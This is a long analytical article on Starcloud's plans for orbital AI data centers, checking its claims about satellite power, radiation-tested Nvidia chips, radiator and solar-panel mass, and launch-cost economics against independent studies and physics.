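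The world's data centers drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, so 17.6 gigawatts running continuously would be more than a third of that. With the earlier 100-kilowatt design, the same 88,000 satellites would supply only 8.8 gigawatts. Reaching any of these totals would require launching all 88,000 satellites, which would take 1,760 Starship launches at 50 satellites each, not counting replacements.

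### The laser order

Starcloud's May 2026 contract with SpaceX is a better guide to the next few years than its FCC application. Starcloud will put two Starlink laser terminals on each of more than 25 satellites and expects the first in orbit within a year, according to SatNow's *Starcloud to Integrate Starlink Mini Lasers Into Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Twenty-five satellites are about 0.03 percent of the 88,000 in the application.

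The computing capacity of the 25 satellites depends on which model they are. Twenty-five Starcloud-3s would supply five megawatts, half of what Johnston hopes to put on one Starship, while 25 satellites the size of Starcloud-2 would supply 200 kilowatts, the same as a single Starcloud-3. The first terminals must be for the smaller satellites, because Johnston does not expect Starcloud-3 before 2028.

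Buying the terminals was sensible. Converge Digest notes that Starlink's lasers already work at scale, which lets Starcloud concentrate on power, cooling and computing. The purchase also makes Starcloud more dependent on SpaceX, which will carry its data as well as launch its satellites.

### The five-gigawatt structure

In its 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, Starcloud originally proposed a five-gigawatt data center with a solar array four kilometers on each side. That size is reasonable, since 16 square kilometers would receive nearly 22 gigawatts of sunlight. The cells would have to turn about 23 percent of it into electricity, slightly more than the 20 percent Johnston now expects from ordinary silicon.

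The launch estimate has held up less well. In the white paper, Starcloud claimed that one launch could carry a 40-megawatt data center. An independent analysis put the number at up to 22 launches. Starcloud's own later figures also contradict the claim:

| Source of the estimate | Power per launch | Launches for 40 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2024 | 40 megawatts | 1 |
| Johnston, March 2026 | 10 megawatts | 4 |
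| Johnston, December 2025 | 5 megawatts | 8 |
| Independent analysis | about 1.8 megawatts | up to 22 |

If Starship carries 100 tons, the white paper's plan requires 400 watts per kilogram, six times what Starcloud now hopes to get from Starcloud-3. One large structure might save some mass by sharing lasers, thrusters and control systems among many chips, but the panels and radiators would still have to grow with the power, so sharing is unlikely to make up a sixfold difference. The number of launches could be anywhere from Johnston's four to the critic's 22, since Starcloud-3's mass is only a target.

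Starcloud-4, as the company described it in August 2026, continues the idea of a very large structure assembled in orbit. At five gigawatts, it would have as much power as 25,000 Starcloud-3 satellites. The FCC application for 88,000 satellites does not cover Starcloud-4, which would need a separate license. Starcloud told the FCC that the satellites in the application would not dock with other spacecraft or operate close to them, and that it would seek separate permission for any later system that did.

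### Why inference comes first

Starcloud told the FCC in February that its constellation would both train AI models and run them. But Johnston is putting off training until someone can assemble a large enough structure in orbit. Starting with inference also lets Starcloud postpone docking. Johnston told SpaceNews that the early work would include writing code, handling back-office tasks and answering customer service requests.

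The laser links are fast enough for that kind of work. Johnston says 25 gigabits per second is a lot for a 200-kilowatt satellite and gives it more outside bandwidth per watt than the average data center on the ground, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words about four characters long. If a satellite had 200 chips and each produced 10,000 tokens a second, the text would fill less than one percent of a 25-gigabit link. Long documents, images and especially video would take much more, but the link has plenty of spare capacity.

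A satellite also has to hold the whole model, since fetching parts of it from a neighbor for each request would be far too slow. This looks feasible too, because Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a system with 72 of them, like the one SpaceX plans to fly, has about 20 terabytes. That is enough for a model with several trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

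The laser links are far too slow for training. In a typical ground cluster, each H100 chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, and faster links join it to the other chips in its server. A hundred chips sharing a satellite's two laser terminals would have half a gigabit per second each, 800 times less. Johnston is therefore right that a string of separate Starcloud-3 satellites could not train a leading model in the usual way.

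He may be too quick to conclude that training needs one solid structure. Researchers have developed training methods in which distant groups of chips exchange data much less often than usual. Training also increasingly includes long stretches in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well, and separate satellites could generate those answers. Satellites could also fly close together so that the laser links between them carry more data. Google has proposed this for its own orbital data centers, with satellites a few hundred meters apart. Starcloud would need new permission to try it because it told the FCC that its satellites would keep their distance from other spacecraft.

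The case for postponing assembly is stronger, because the technology is so young. In November 2026 Caltech (2026) announced that a robot had built a structure in orbit by itself, in a demonstration funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The same month, Starfish Space gave up on its first Otter, a spacecraft for servicing satellites, after losing contact with it during a test mission for NASA (Wall, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*). Rendezvous Robotics, which is developing spacecraft that assemble themselves, had raised a $20 million seed round only in October (Jewett, 2026, *Rendezvous Robotics Shifts Focus to Spacecraft that Autonomously Build Themselves in Orbit*). Nobody has assembled anything close to a four-kilometer array in space, and a company whose first product depended on one would have nothing to sell for years.

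## What flights and ground tests have shown

Starcloud has flown one satellite, Starcloud-1, which launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on November 2, 2025. The 60-kilogram satellite carried five Nvidia chips, the most powerful of them an H100. The company designed, built and launched it in 21 months with $3 million of early funding, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Space Infrastructure Startup Raises $170 Million in Series A Round*.

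Spacecraft normally carry chips hardened against radiation, which Johnston says are at least 100 times less powerful than the best commercial ones. Starcloud instead adapted a standard H100. Johnston told MCJ that its engineers removed 80 percent of the hardware's mass, including the heatsinks, the casing and the converter for mains electricity. The flight showed that a chip built for an ordinary data center can do useful calculations in orbit. But Starcloud-1 has little in common with Starcloud-3 apart from the type of chip, and Johnston told McKinsey that calling Starcloud-1 a data center "is a stretch".

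### What Starcloud-1 ran

In its first weeks, the satellite trained NanoGPT, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, on the complete works of Shakespeare. The result was not very good. GeekWire quotes one of its answers as "They can it like you from me speak." The quality of the answers matters little, because the aim was to find out whether the H100 could complete a training run. But a model this small fits on one chip, so the run did not test linking many chips together, which is the hard part of training a leading model.

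Starcloud-1 also ran an already trained model from Google. Starcloud's web page describes it as "a version of Gemini", Google's flagship, but the model's output identified it as Gemma, a family of much smaller models that anyone can download. The same page includes congratulations from Google DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who also calls it Gemma.

The third job was closer to what Starcloud wants to sell from its small satellites. Capella Space's satellites make images from radar echoes, and in December 2025 Starcloud was planning to analyze some of their data in orbit. By the end of March, The Next Web reported that Starcloud was doing so. Nobody outside the company has verified its claimed firsts, as The Next Web noted in August. Nvidia studied the flight data before investing, but the data is still private.

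One of the five chips, an Nvidia A6000, failed during the launch. The sample is too small to give a useful failure rate, because one failure in five is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent. Surviving the launch is one of the problems that Starcloud is working on with Nvidia, since a chip that fails on the way up is useless for the satellite's whole life.

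### Cooling by melting

Starcloud submerged the chips, motherboard and power system in a material that melts as it warms. Melting absorbs a lot of heat while the temperature stays nearly constant. Once all the material has melted, the chips have to stop or slow down until it loses its heat to space and solidifies again.

Starcloud has not named the material, but paraffin wax, a common choice, absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts. Ten kilograms of wax could absorb one kilowatt for 33 minutes. The method doesn't scale to Starcloud-3, because even three tons of wax, the mass of the entire satellite, would absorb 200 kilowatts for only 50 minutes. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1's system can't run continuously and that its purpose was only to prove the hardware worked.

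Starcloud-1 has no pumped coolant or unfolding radiator, so its flight left Starcloud-3's cooling system untested.

The satellite is also short of electricity. Its peak power is one kilowatt, and Johnston told MCJ that it runs on batteries much of the time. This probably explains the promise that Starcloud-2 would generate 100 times as much power, even though its rating is only eight times as high. If the promise refers to solar panel output, Starcloud-1's panels produce about 80 watts, enough to run the satellite at peak power for about two hours a day.

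### How reliable the H100 has been

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the H100 had not yet had a problem that required a restart. He said that power delivery and the solid-state drives might need more attention, but did not say what had gone wrong. Both matter as much as the chip, because the H100 needs electricity to run and the drives to load a model.

The clean record is encouraging but covers very little running time. *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, a discussion of running large numbers of chips, includes an estimate by the engineer thundergolfer that an H100 on the ground has an error that forces a reset about every 50 days. Johnston gave his interview shortly after the February FCC filing, so the satellite had been in orbit for at least three months. At two hours a day, three months comes to little more than a week of running at full power. An ordinary H100 would run that long without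 a reset about 86 percent of the time, and one that failed five times as often would do so nearly half the time.

Starcloud-1's early record therefore rules out daily crashes, which were a real possibility before the flight, but it can't show that H100s are as reliable in orbit as on Earth. Johnston says a failure rate just 10 percent higher would cancel the savings on energy, and a difference that small is hard to measure. The random variation in a count of failures is roughly its square root, so 400 failures are uncertain by about 20, or 5 percent. Detecting a 10 percent difference with any confidence would take at least about that many failures. At one reset every 50 days, a single H100 would have to run nonstop for 55 years to reach 400. Permanent failures are rarer than resets, so measuring their rate would take even longer.

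Starcloud could improve this evidence without another launch by publishing how many hours each chip has run since November 2025 and every error it has had.

### Five years of radiation in a day

In orbit, fast charged particles constantly pass through a satellite's electronics. Over the years, they leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, which changes how its transistors switch. A single particle can also immediately flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, crash the chip, or start a short circuit that destroys it unless something cuts the power quickly.

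Starcloud has used particle accelerators to test chips for these effects. By spring 2026, it had done three rounds of tests with protons at a cyclotron in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Johnston told SpaceNews. Heavy ions, such as iron nuclei, are much rarer than protons in low orbit, but each leaves far more energy along its path and can upset circuits that withstand protons.

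According to Johnston, a beam can deliver five years' worth of radiation in 24 hours, about 1,800 times the natural rate. This works for testing sudden errors because they depend mainly on how many particles hit the chip, not how quickly they arrive. Engineers run the chip in the beam, count its errors and convert the count into a rate for orbit. For example, if five years' worth of protons caused 100 crashes, the same chip in orbit should crash about once every 18 days. Engineers can then estimate how much a given thickness of shielding would help.

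Starcloud has used its results to choose shielding and to write software that deals with flipped bits. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a few of the findings had surprised the team, but he would not describe them because they are part of the company's core intellectual property. Outsiders therefore don't know how many chips Starcloud tested, how many errors they had or whether any failed permanently.

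A one-day test is less reliable for damage that builds up slowly. Some trapped charge leaks away over months, so the test can overstate the damage a processor would suffer in orbit. But some transistors used in voltage regulators are damaged more when the same dose arrives slowly, so the test could underestimate problems with power delivery, one of the two areas that Johnston says may need more work.

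Heavy ions from an accelerator can also stop in a chip's packaging before they reach the transistors, whereas cosmic rays in space often have enough energy to pass through. This makes AI chips hard to test, because they have several layers of memory stacked next to the processor. A day of beam testing doesn't reproduce five years of heat, electrical stress and repeated warming and cooling.

The results also apply only to the chips that Starcloud tested. Nvidia's Rubin chips have different circuits and memory from the H100, so Starcloud will have to repeat the tests for them and for any other chip a partner wants to install.

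Flight data avoids some of these problems, but it depends on the orbit. Starcloud-3's orbit would take it near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from solar storms. Radiation is generally stronger in that orbit than in lower orbits closer to the equator. The prototype that Boyle reported would go around the Moon in 2028 will be exposed to different radiation, because it will spend most of its time outside the Earth's magnetic field.

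### When a flipped bit matters

Johnston argues that AI work naturally tolerates radiation. He told Sequoia Capital that if you ask ChatGPT twice for a poem about space, you get two different poems of the same quality. In his view, a flipped bit in most parts of the calculation likewise changes the answer without making it worse.

He is right that many flipped bits do no harm, though the main reason is that a model's answer depends on billions of numbers, so a small error in one usually has little effect. Many models store these numbers in a 16-bit format that uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for finer detail. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which is very unlikely to matter. Flipping the highest scale bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can turn everything calculated from it into nonsense.

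The comparison with the two poems is weaker. ChatGPT varies its answers by choosing at random among words the model has rated as likely. A flipped bit can corrupt those ratings and make the program choose a word that makes no sense. The model then bases the rest of its answer on that word.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on where the flip happens. An error in a temporary result affects one answer, but if the flip changes one of the model's stored parameters, it affects every answer until the satellite reloads the model. A flip in a memory address or in the operating system can crash the whole computer. The memory in data-center chips such as the H100 corrects single flipped bits, which removes many of these errors, but the arithmetic circuits have less protection.

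How much an error matters also depends on the task. One odd word does little harm to a poem, but a computer program with one wrong character may not run, and one wrong digit makes an invoice incorrect. Johnston's list of early work for the full constellation includes writing code and back-office tasks, where errors matter more than in his example. An error in a radar analysis could give the wrong location for a ship.

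The H100's lack of restarts is weak evidence that it avoided errors of this kind, because a chip can give a wrong answer without crashing. Starcloud could look for them by running identical calculations in orbit and on the ground and comparing the results bit by bit. It could also protect important work by running it twice, which would double the computing required.

### Starcloud-2

Starcloud-2, rated at about eight kilowatts, is the more important test because it will be the first to fly the pumped coolant and unfolding radiator that Starcloud-3 needs. The Next Web calls the radiator the largest deployable one flown on a private satellite. The payload includes several H100s, a newer Nvidia Blackwell chip, a server blade from Amazon's cloud business and a computer for mining bitcoin. Starcloud will be able to compare how they perform in the same conditions, though it will have only a few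 of each.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital in early 2026 that the cooling system had worked in vacuum chambers. That spring he mentioned a radiator mock-up to SpaceNews, which suggests that the flight version was not yet finished.

A test chamber on the ground can reproduce the vacuum and temperatures of space but not weightlessness. In orbit, bubbles in the coolant don't rise to the top, where a designer could trap them, and they can collect in the pump and stop the flow. Large folding panels also behave differently when they don't have to support their own weight, so a radiator that opens properly in a laboratory can jam in space. Once the radiator is open, tiny meteoroids can puncture it and let the coolant out. The most useful result from Starcloud-2 would be several months at full power with the chips at a steady temperature.

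Starcloud-2's launch date has moved several times. On an early web page, Starcloud promised that the satellite would be "fully operational" by 2026. In December 2025, Johnston told GeekWire that it would launch in October 2026, and The Next Web repeated that date at the end of March. That spring, Johnston estimated to SpaceNews that the launch was eight months away, which meant between November and January. By August, Starcloud had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared rocket flights in 2027.

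That was still the plan in early December 2026, and Starcloud does not appear to have announced a launch month. It originally planned to launch one satellite in 2026 and a very similar one, Starcloud-2.1, in 2027. The second may therefore be on time, but the first has been delayed by at least two months and possibly by more than a year.

The delay matters for Starcloud-3 because the company is already building production lines for it. If Starcloud-2 launches in mid-2027, Starcloud will not have a full year of results until mid-2028, the earliest Johnston has said Starcloud-3 could fly. Any serious problem with the radiator would then force Starcloud either to change a design it was preparing to mass-produce or to wait.

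### From 1 kilowatt to 8 to 200

Starcloud-3 would have 25 times the power of Starcloud-2, a much bigger increase than the previous eightfold one. Much of the design may scale up as simply as Johnston expects, since if a pump works in weightlessness at eight kilowatts, a larger one probably will too.

Results from unfolding Starcloud-2's radiator are harder to extrapolate to Starcloud-3. The consultancy BCG estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs roughly 400 square meters of radiator. At that ratio, Starcloud-2 would need about 32 square meters and Starcloud-3 about 800. A structure that large has many more hinges and joints that can fail, and it bends and vibrates more easily. Starcloud-3 would also have to fold to fit Starship's dispenser and survive launch on a different rocket from Starcloud-2's, and Starcloud-2 cannot test either. An intermediate satellite of perhaps 50 kilowatts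 would reduce the risk, but Starcloud has not announced one.

Starcloud-2 should provide much better evidence about the chips because it can run them around the clock. If it carries the equivalent of eight H100s and they fail as often as they do on Earth, it will record about 58 resets in a year. The two satellites together would record about 117, enough to detect a failure rate 20 percent higher than on the ground but not the 10 percent increase that Johnston worries about. Detecting that would take 400 resets, which one Starcloud-3 with 72 chips would record in about nine months. Starcloud may therefore have to build its first full-size satellite before it can tell whether the chips are reliable enough.

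If Starcloud-2 launches in 2027, it will not complete a five-year life in orbit until 2032. Customers who want to install their chips before then will have to rely on the beam tests and a few years of flight data.

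## Whether physics allows a 200-kilowatt satellite of three tons

No law of physics rules out Starcloud-3. Solar panels and radiators of a believable size could power and cool 200 kilowatts of chips. The hard part is making them light enough for a three-ton satellite. The calculations below are an outside check based on physical constants, Johnston's statements and published figures for spacecraft parts.

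### How large the solar panels have to be

The 735 square meters of panels calculated earlier, nearly three tennis courts, is a minimum. It assumes that the panels are new and face the Sun directly, and that no power is lost between the panels and the chips.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026), a sizing study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that 8 percent of the power is lost in conversion and distribution and that the panels lose 15 percent of their output over the satellite's life. With those losses, a satellite needs about 940 square meters of panels to still have 200 kilowatts to use in its last year. The study also adds a quarter to the power needed for computing, to run pumps, lasers and other equipment. If Starcloud's 200 kilowatts is for the chips alone, the total rises to about 1,170 square meters, or four and a half tennis courts.

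Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI1 would have 150 kilowatts of panels producing 250 watts per square meter. At that rate, Starcloud-3 would need 800 square meters of panels, so Johnston's "several tennis courts" is a fair description.

### Eight times the energy

Whether Johnston is right that a panel produces eight times as much energy in orbit depends on the site on Earth. Manufacturers rate panels under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, and a solar farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of that rating. A farm with a capacity factor of 25 percent therefore produces as much as it would under constant sunlight of 250 watts per square meter. In an orbit that gets 1,361 watts per square meter 95 percent of the time, the equivalent figure is 1,293 watts per square meter.

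| Site on Earth | Capacity factor | Gain from putting the panel in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, with panels that follow the Sun | 30% | 4.3 times |
| Sunny | 25% | 5.2 times |
| Fairly sunny | 20% | 6.5 times |
| Mixed weather | 16% | 8.1 times |
| Cloudy, as in much of northern Europe | 11% | 11.8 times |

Johnston's figure is right for a place with mixed weather. But a company building a solar-powered data center on the ground would choose a sunny one, so a gain of four to six times is a fairer figure.

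Parrack and Moorhouse give a lower range, three to five times, for good sites. They applied capacity factors of 20 to 30 percent to the 1,361 watts per square meter available in space instead of the 1,000 that manufacturers use to rate panels, which overstates the ground panels' output by about a third. Correcting this raises their range to roughly four to six and a half times.

Johnston told MCJ that constant sunlight requires an altitude of around 1,200 kilometers, but Starcloud's FCC application is for 600 to 850 kilometers. Satellites in the lower orbit get slightly less sunlight but can be lighter. Johnston said the stronger radiation at 1,200 kilometers would probably require glass over the solar cells, whereas a much thinner film is enough at the lower altitude.

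### How large the radiator has to be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface emits:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits, about 0.9 for good radiator paint. With that paint, each square meter emits 557 watts at 50 degrees Celsius, the temperature Johnston gave MCJ, and 989 watts at 100 degrees.

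A radiator also absorbs heat, which reduces the amount it can remove from the chips. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, each face of a radiator edge-on to the Earth absorbs about 54 watts of the planet's infrared light per square meter. Parrack and Moorhouse originally calculated about 5 watts because they used the paint's low absorption of sunlight. A reader pointed out that a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and calculated 53 watts. Parrack and Moorhouse accepted the correction, which lowered their estimate of the radiator's performance by about 8 percent.

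Direct sunlight adds much more. White paint that has aged somewhat absorbs perhaps 20 percent of it, or 272 watts per square meter. The table shows how large a flat panel would need to be to shed 200 kilowatts.

| Arrangement | At 50°C | At 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| One face, no absorbed heat | 359 m² | 202 m² |
| One face, shaded from the Sun | 398 m² | 214 m² |
| Two faces, no absorbed heat | 180 m² | 101 m² |
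| Two faces, edge-on to the Sun | 199 m² | 107 m² |
| Two faces, one in full sunlight | 273 m² | 125 m² |

Every one of these panels is smaller than the solar array, so the common objection that the radiators would be impossibly large is wrong. The real areas would be somewhat larger, because a radiator also faces parts of its own satellite. If the satellite blocked 15 percent of the radiator's view, the two-sided panel at 50 degrees would grow from 199 to about 240 square meters. BCG's estimate implies 800 square meters for Starcloud-3, about twice the area of a one-sided panel at 50 degrees. A radiator that large would make sense if it ran much cooler or included a very generous safety margin.

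SpaceX's design is closer to the figures in the table. The AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiator for an average computing load of 120 kilowatts, according to *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* in Tom's Hardware. If both faces radiate and neither is in the Sun, the panel would have to run at about 56 degrees at that average load and 73 degrees at the peak load of 150 kilowatts. Scaled up to an average load of 200 kilowatts, the radiator would cover 183 square meters.

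### Emitting heat toward the Sun

Johnston also told MCJ that a radiator can emit about 80 percent as much heat toward the Sun as away from it, because the sunlit side still faces mostly deep space. The Sun takes up very little of the sky, but it delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it.

At 100 degrees, he is nearly right. The shaded face sheds 935 watts per square meter and the sunlit one 663, or 71 percent as much. Fresh paint that absorbs only 15 percent of sunlight would raise that to 78 percent. At the 50 degrees he gave in the same interview, however, the sunlit face sheds only 46 percent as much as the shaded one. Reaching 80 percent at that temperature would take a surface that absorbs about 7 percent of sunlight, which is closer to the mirrored tiles on some satellites than to white paint. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids the problem, but the radiator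 then has to stick out at a right angle to the solar panels.

### Whether a heat pump helps

Without a heat pump, the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out. Turyshev notes that a radiator at 77 degrees is already close to the limit once the temperature drops between chip, coolant and panel are included. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that hotter chips leak more current. Johnston's heat pump would let the radiator run hotter than the coolant leaving the chips.

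The least electricity a heat pump can use is the heat it moves, multiplied by the temperature rise and divided by the starting temperature in kelvin. Moving 200 kilowatts from 60 to 100 degrees Celsius, as in his example, takes at least 200 × 40 ÷ 333, or 24 kilowatts. A real pump might be half as efficient and use 48 kilowatts, so the radiator would have to shed 248.

| | No pump, radiator at 60°C | Pump, radiator at 100°C |
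|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the pump | 0 | 48 kW |
| Heat to shed | 200 kW | 248 kW |
| Two-faced radiator, edge-on to the Sun | 174 m² | 133 m² |
| Extra solar panels | 0 | 176 m² |

The pump saves 41 square meters of radiator but adds 176 square meters of solar panels. At 5 kilograms per square meter, a mid-range figure for radiators, the smaller radiator saves about 200 kilograms. The extra panels would weigh about 290 kilograms even at 165 watts per kilogram, the best figure in the spacecraft survey that Turyshev uses, and the pump would add more. With a nearly ideal pump or a very heavy radiator, the pump could save mass overall. If the 200 kilowatts is everything the panels produce, the pump would also leave only about 161 kilowatts for the chips. Starcloud would probably do better with a larger, cooler radiator.

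### A radiator ten times lighter than the Space Station's

The tenfold saving Johnston described to SpaceNews is in mass per watt. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, the station's system sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat from 422 square meters, or 166 watts per square meter.

Much of the improvement comes from running the radiator hotter. Parrack and Moorhouse put the station's radiators at about −40 degrees. A surface at 50 degrees emits 3.7 times as much heat as one at −40, and a surface at 100 degrees emits 6.6 times as much. The station's panels weigh 14 to 17 kilograms per square meter. To emit ten times as much heat per kilogram, Starcloud's would have to weigh no more than 5 to 6 kilograms per square meter at 50 degrees, or 9 to 11 at 100.

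Engineers have already designed radiator panels that light. *Radiative Cooling Specific Power*, an anonymous compilation of engineering figures, lists two at 5.8 and 7.2 kilograms per square meter and a newer folding design at 1.9. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10, including the structure and puncture protection. Starcloud's tenfold claim is therefore believable, but the company still has to use Starcloud-2 to show that its radiator unfolds and works in orbit.

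But a tenfold improvement is not enough to keep the satellite to three tons. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that the station's system sheds 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At ten times that, or 130 watts per kilogram, a 200-kilowatt radiator would weigh about 1.5 tons, half the satellite's mass.

Starcloud was already making the tenfold claim in October 2025, when TBPN Digest reported a satellite of about four tons and at least 100 kilowatts. That is at most 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and the radiator would have made up about a fifth of the mass. The March 2026 plan called for only 15 kilograms per kilowatt, but Johnston still described the radiator the same way that spring. Unless the radiator has improved by more than he says, nearly all the reduction in mass per kilowatt has to come from the rest of the satellite.

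### Dividing up three tons

The budget below divides those 15 kilograms per kilowatt. It uses favorable published figures for everything except the radiator, which gets whatever mass is left.

| Part | Mass | Per kilowatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1,210 kg | 6.1 kg | 165 watts per kilogram, the top of Turyshev's range |
| Chips and their equipment | 500 kg | 2.5 kg | Nvidia's approximate figure for Kyber Galaxy |
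| Structure, steering, propulsion, lasers and shielding | 355 kg | 1.8 kg | Turyshev's lowest figures for a 100-kilowatt satellite |
| Radiator and coolant | 935 kg | 4.7 kg | What remains |
| Total | 3,000 kg | 15 kg | |

The radiator would have to shed about 214 watts per kilogram, 16 times as much as the station's. With Starcloud's radiator, which would shed ten times as much per kilogram as the station's, a 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh 3.6 tons. A three-ton satellite with that radiator would produce about 163 kilowatts.

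This budget favors Starcloud. It uses the lowest structural mass for a satellite with half the power, and it includes no extra panel capacity to offset aging and no reserve mass. Turyshev adds 10 to 25 percent to the mass of everything except a satellite's panels and radiators, because new spacecraft tend to gain weight during development.

Lighter solar panels are the most promising way to close the gap. At 165 watts per kilogram, panels with 20 percent efficiency weigh 1.65 kilograms per square meter. Starcloud would have to halve that to about 0.8 kilograms to make room for the tenfold radiator. Ordinary silicon wafers weigh around 0.35 kilograms per square meter, which would leave less than half a kilogram for the covering, wiring and unfolding frame. Starcloud can use the same cells as a solar farm, but a solar farm's panels would be too heavy because their glass and aluminum would weigh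 about eight tons over this area.

Much lighter materials exist. Payload's *Starpath Unveils New Ultra-Thin Space Solar Panels* describes a product that weighs 73 grams per square meter. If it were as efficient as ordinary silicon, enough for Starcloud-3 would weigh 54 kilograms, though the frame to unfold it and hold it flat could weigh several times more. It costs around $15 per watt, or $3 million for 200 kilowatts. Johnston expects to pay less than $1 million per satellite for everything except the chips, so this product is too expensive for him at its current price.

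### What independent engineers calculate

Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt delivered to the chips, so a 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh 6.8 to 11.8 tons, compared with Starcloud's three. The solar panels alone would weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt, more than Starcloud allows for the whole satellite.

Most of the difference comes from his assumptions. He uses panels of 100 watts per kilogram, adds a quarter to the power for other equipment, and sizes everything for the end of the satellite's life. His radiator weighs 5 kilograms per square meter of effective radiating area, so a panel of the same weight that radiated from both faces would halve the radiator's mass. Starcloud could reasonably hope to beat each of these figures. With the best panels in his range, a two-sided radiator, no extra power for other equipment and his lowest value for the rest of the satellite,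 the total falls to about 18 kilograms per kilowatt, or 3.6 tons. The budget with Starcloud's tenfold radiator gives the same total, and both depend on nearly everything going well.

Parrack and Moorhouse are more optimistic about cooling. They calculate that carbon-fiber radiators at 40 degrees could shed 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram. At the upper end of that range, the radiators would fit easily within Starcloud's mass budget. Their panels weigh 2.4 kilograms per square meter, about half of what Turyshev assumes. They say that engineers have demonstrated the coating, the light construction and the warmer operation separately but have not combined them at this scale.

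*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) presents a preliminary design for a 5-kilogram radiator panel, two meters by three, that sheds about 2 kilowatts. That works out to about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, less than half the low end of Turyshev's range.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Mass to shed 200 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 | 15.4 tons |
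| Turyshev, main case | 100 | 2.0 tons |
| Starcloud's tenfold claim | 130 | 1.5 tons |
| Required by the three-ton budget | 214 | 0.9 tons |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | 170–360 | 0.6–1.2 tons |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | 400 | 0.5 tons |

These studies all find that a satellite can get rid of the heat, but their estimates of the equipment's weight differ. Part of the difference comes from protection against punctures. In Turyshev's model, the expected number of punctures rises in proportion to the radiator's area and its time in orbit, so a large radiator needs separate sections that valves can shut off. Starlink's record provides little evidence about this risk because its satellites apparently don't pump coolant through their radiators, as one reader of Parrack and Moorhouse observed. Starcloud saves some mass by not planning repairs. *Operations,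 Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* finds that replaceable panels, detachable couplings and spare pumps make the cooling system heavier.

Another way to save mass is to get rid of the separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite made of thousands of small panels, each of which would generate power, hold chips and radiate their heat at about 20 to 30 degrees. The heat would travel only a short distance, without any moving parts. But the chips would be scattered across the array, which doesn't suit Starcloud's plan to offer partners a box for their own hardware.

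SpaceX has chosen a layout closer to Starcloud's and a similar target. It lists the AI1 at 70 kilowatts per ton, compared with 67 for Starcloud-3. The AI1 would therefore weigh 2.1 tons if the figure refers to peak power, or 1.7 tons if it refers to average power. Reaching that target would be a large advance for SpaceX too. Johnston put the next Starlink satellite, the V3, at 20 kilowatts, which is only 10 kilowatts per ton if it weighs about two tons. The comparison exaggerates the advance, because a data center doesn't need Starlink's heavy antennas.

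Starcloud's target is more credible because SpaceX, which has built more than 10,000 satellites, has set nearly the same one. But SpaceX's AI1 satellite has not flown either. SpaceX hopes to begin producing it in quantity as early as late 2027, so it may show that a satellite can reach this specific power before Starcloud, its competitor, does.

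## Whether the cost claims add up

Rocket companies charge by the kilogram, so a satellite's mass strongly affects the cost of its computing. Johnston says computing in orbit becomes as cheap as computing on the ground once launch costs about $500 per kilogram. That can be true if the alternative on Earth is an expensive site with expensive power. His electricity prices, 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for Starcloud-3 and eventually less than half a cent, are much harder to support. At $500 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost about 17 cents for every kilowatt-hour the satellite produced in its life.

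### Johnston's argument

Johnston starts from solar power, which he calls the cheapest energy on Earth. In his interviews with MCJ and Sequoia Capital, he said that a solar farm has three large costs: land with permits, batteries for the night, and the panels. A satellite in constant sunlight needs no land, hardly any batteries and, by his figure, one-eighth as many panels. Its main extra cost is the launch. By his reasoning, orbit is cheaper once the launch costs less than the land, batteries and panels it saves. He puts the break-even launch price at around $500 per kilogram and says rising land costs are pushing it toward $1,000.

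Johnston told MCJ that beaming the power to the ground instead would break even only at a launch price of about $50, because 90 to 95 percent of the energy would be lost on the way down.

Starcloud has not published the calculation behind its figure of $500 per kilogram, but a rough estimate based on a solar farm comes close to it. In a sunny place, supplying 200 kilowatts of constant power takes about 800 kilowatts of panels, which cost $800,000 at $1 per watt installed. Sixteen hours of battery storage at $200 per kilowatt-hour adds $640,000. The total is $1.44 million, close to the $1.5 million it costs to launch a three-ton satellite at $500 per kilogram.

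Land hardly affects this calculation. A farm of that size covers perhaps five acres, so land would have to cost about $300,000 an acre, dozens of times the price of American farmland, to raise the break-even price to $1,000. Permits and years of waiting can cost a company that much, but those costs come from delay and vary enormously from place to place.

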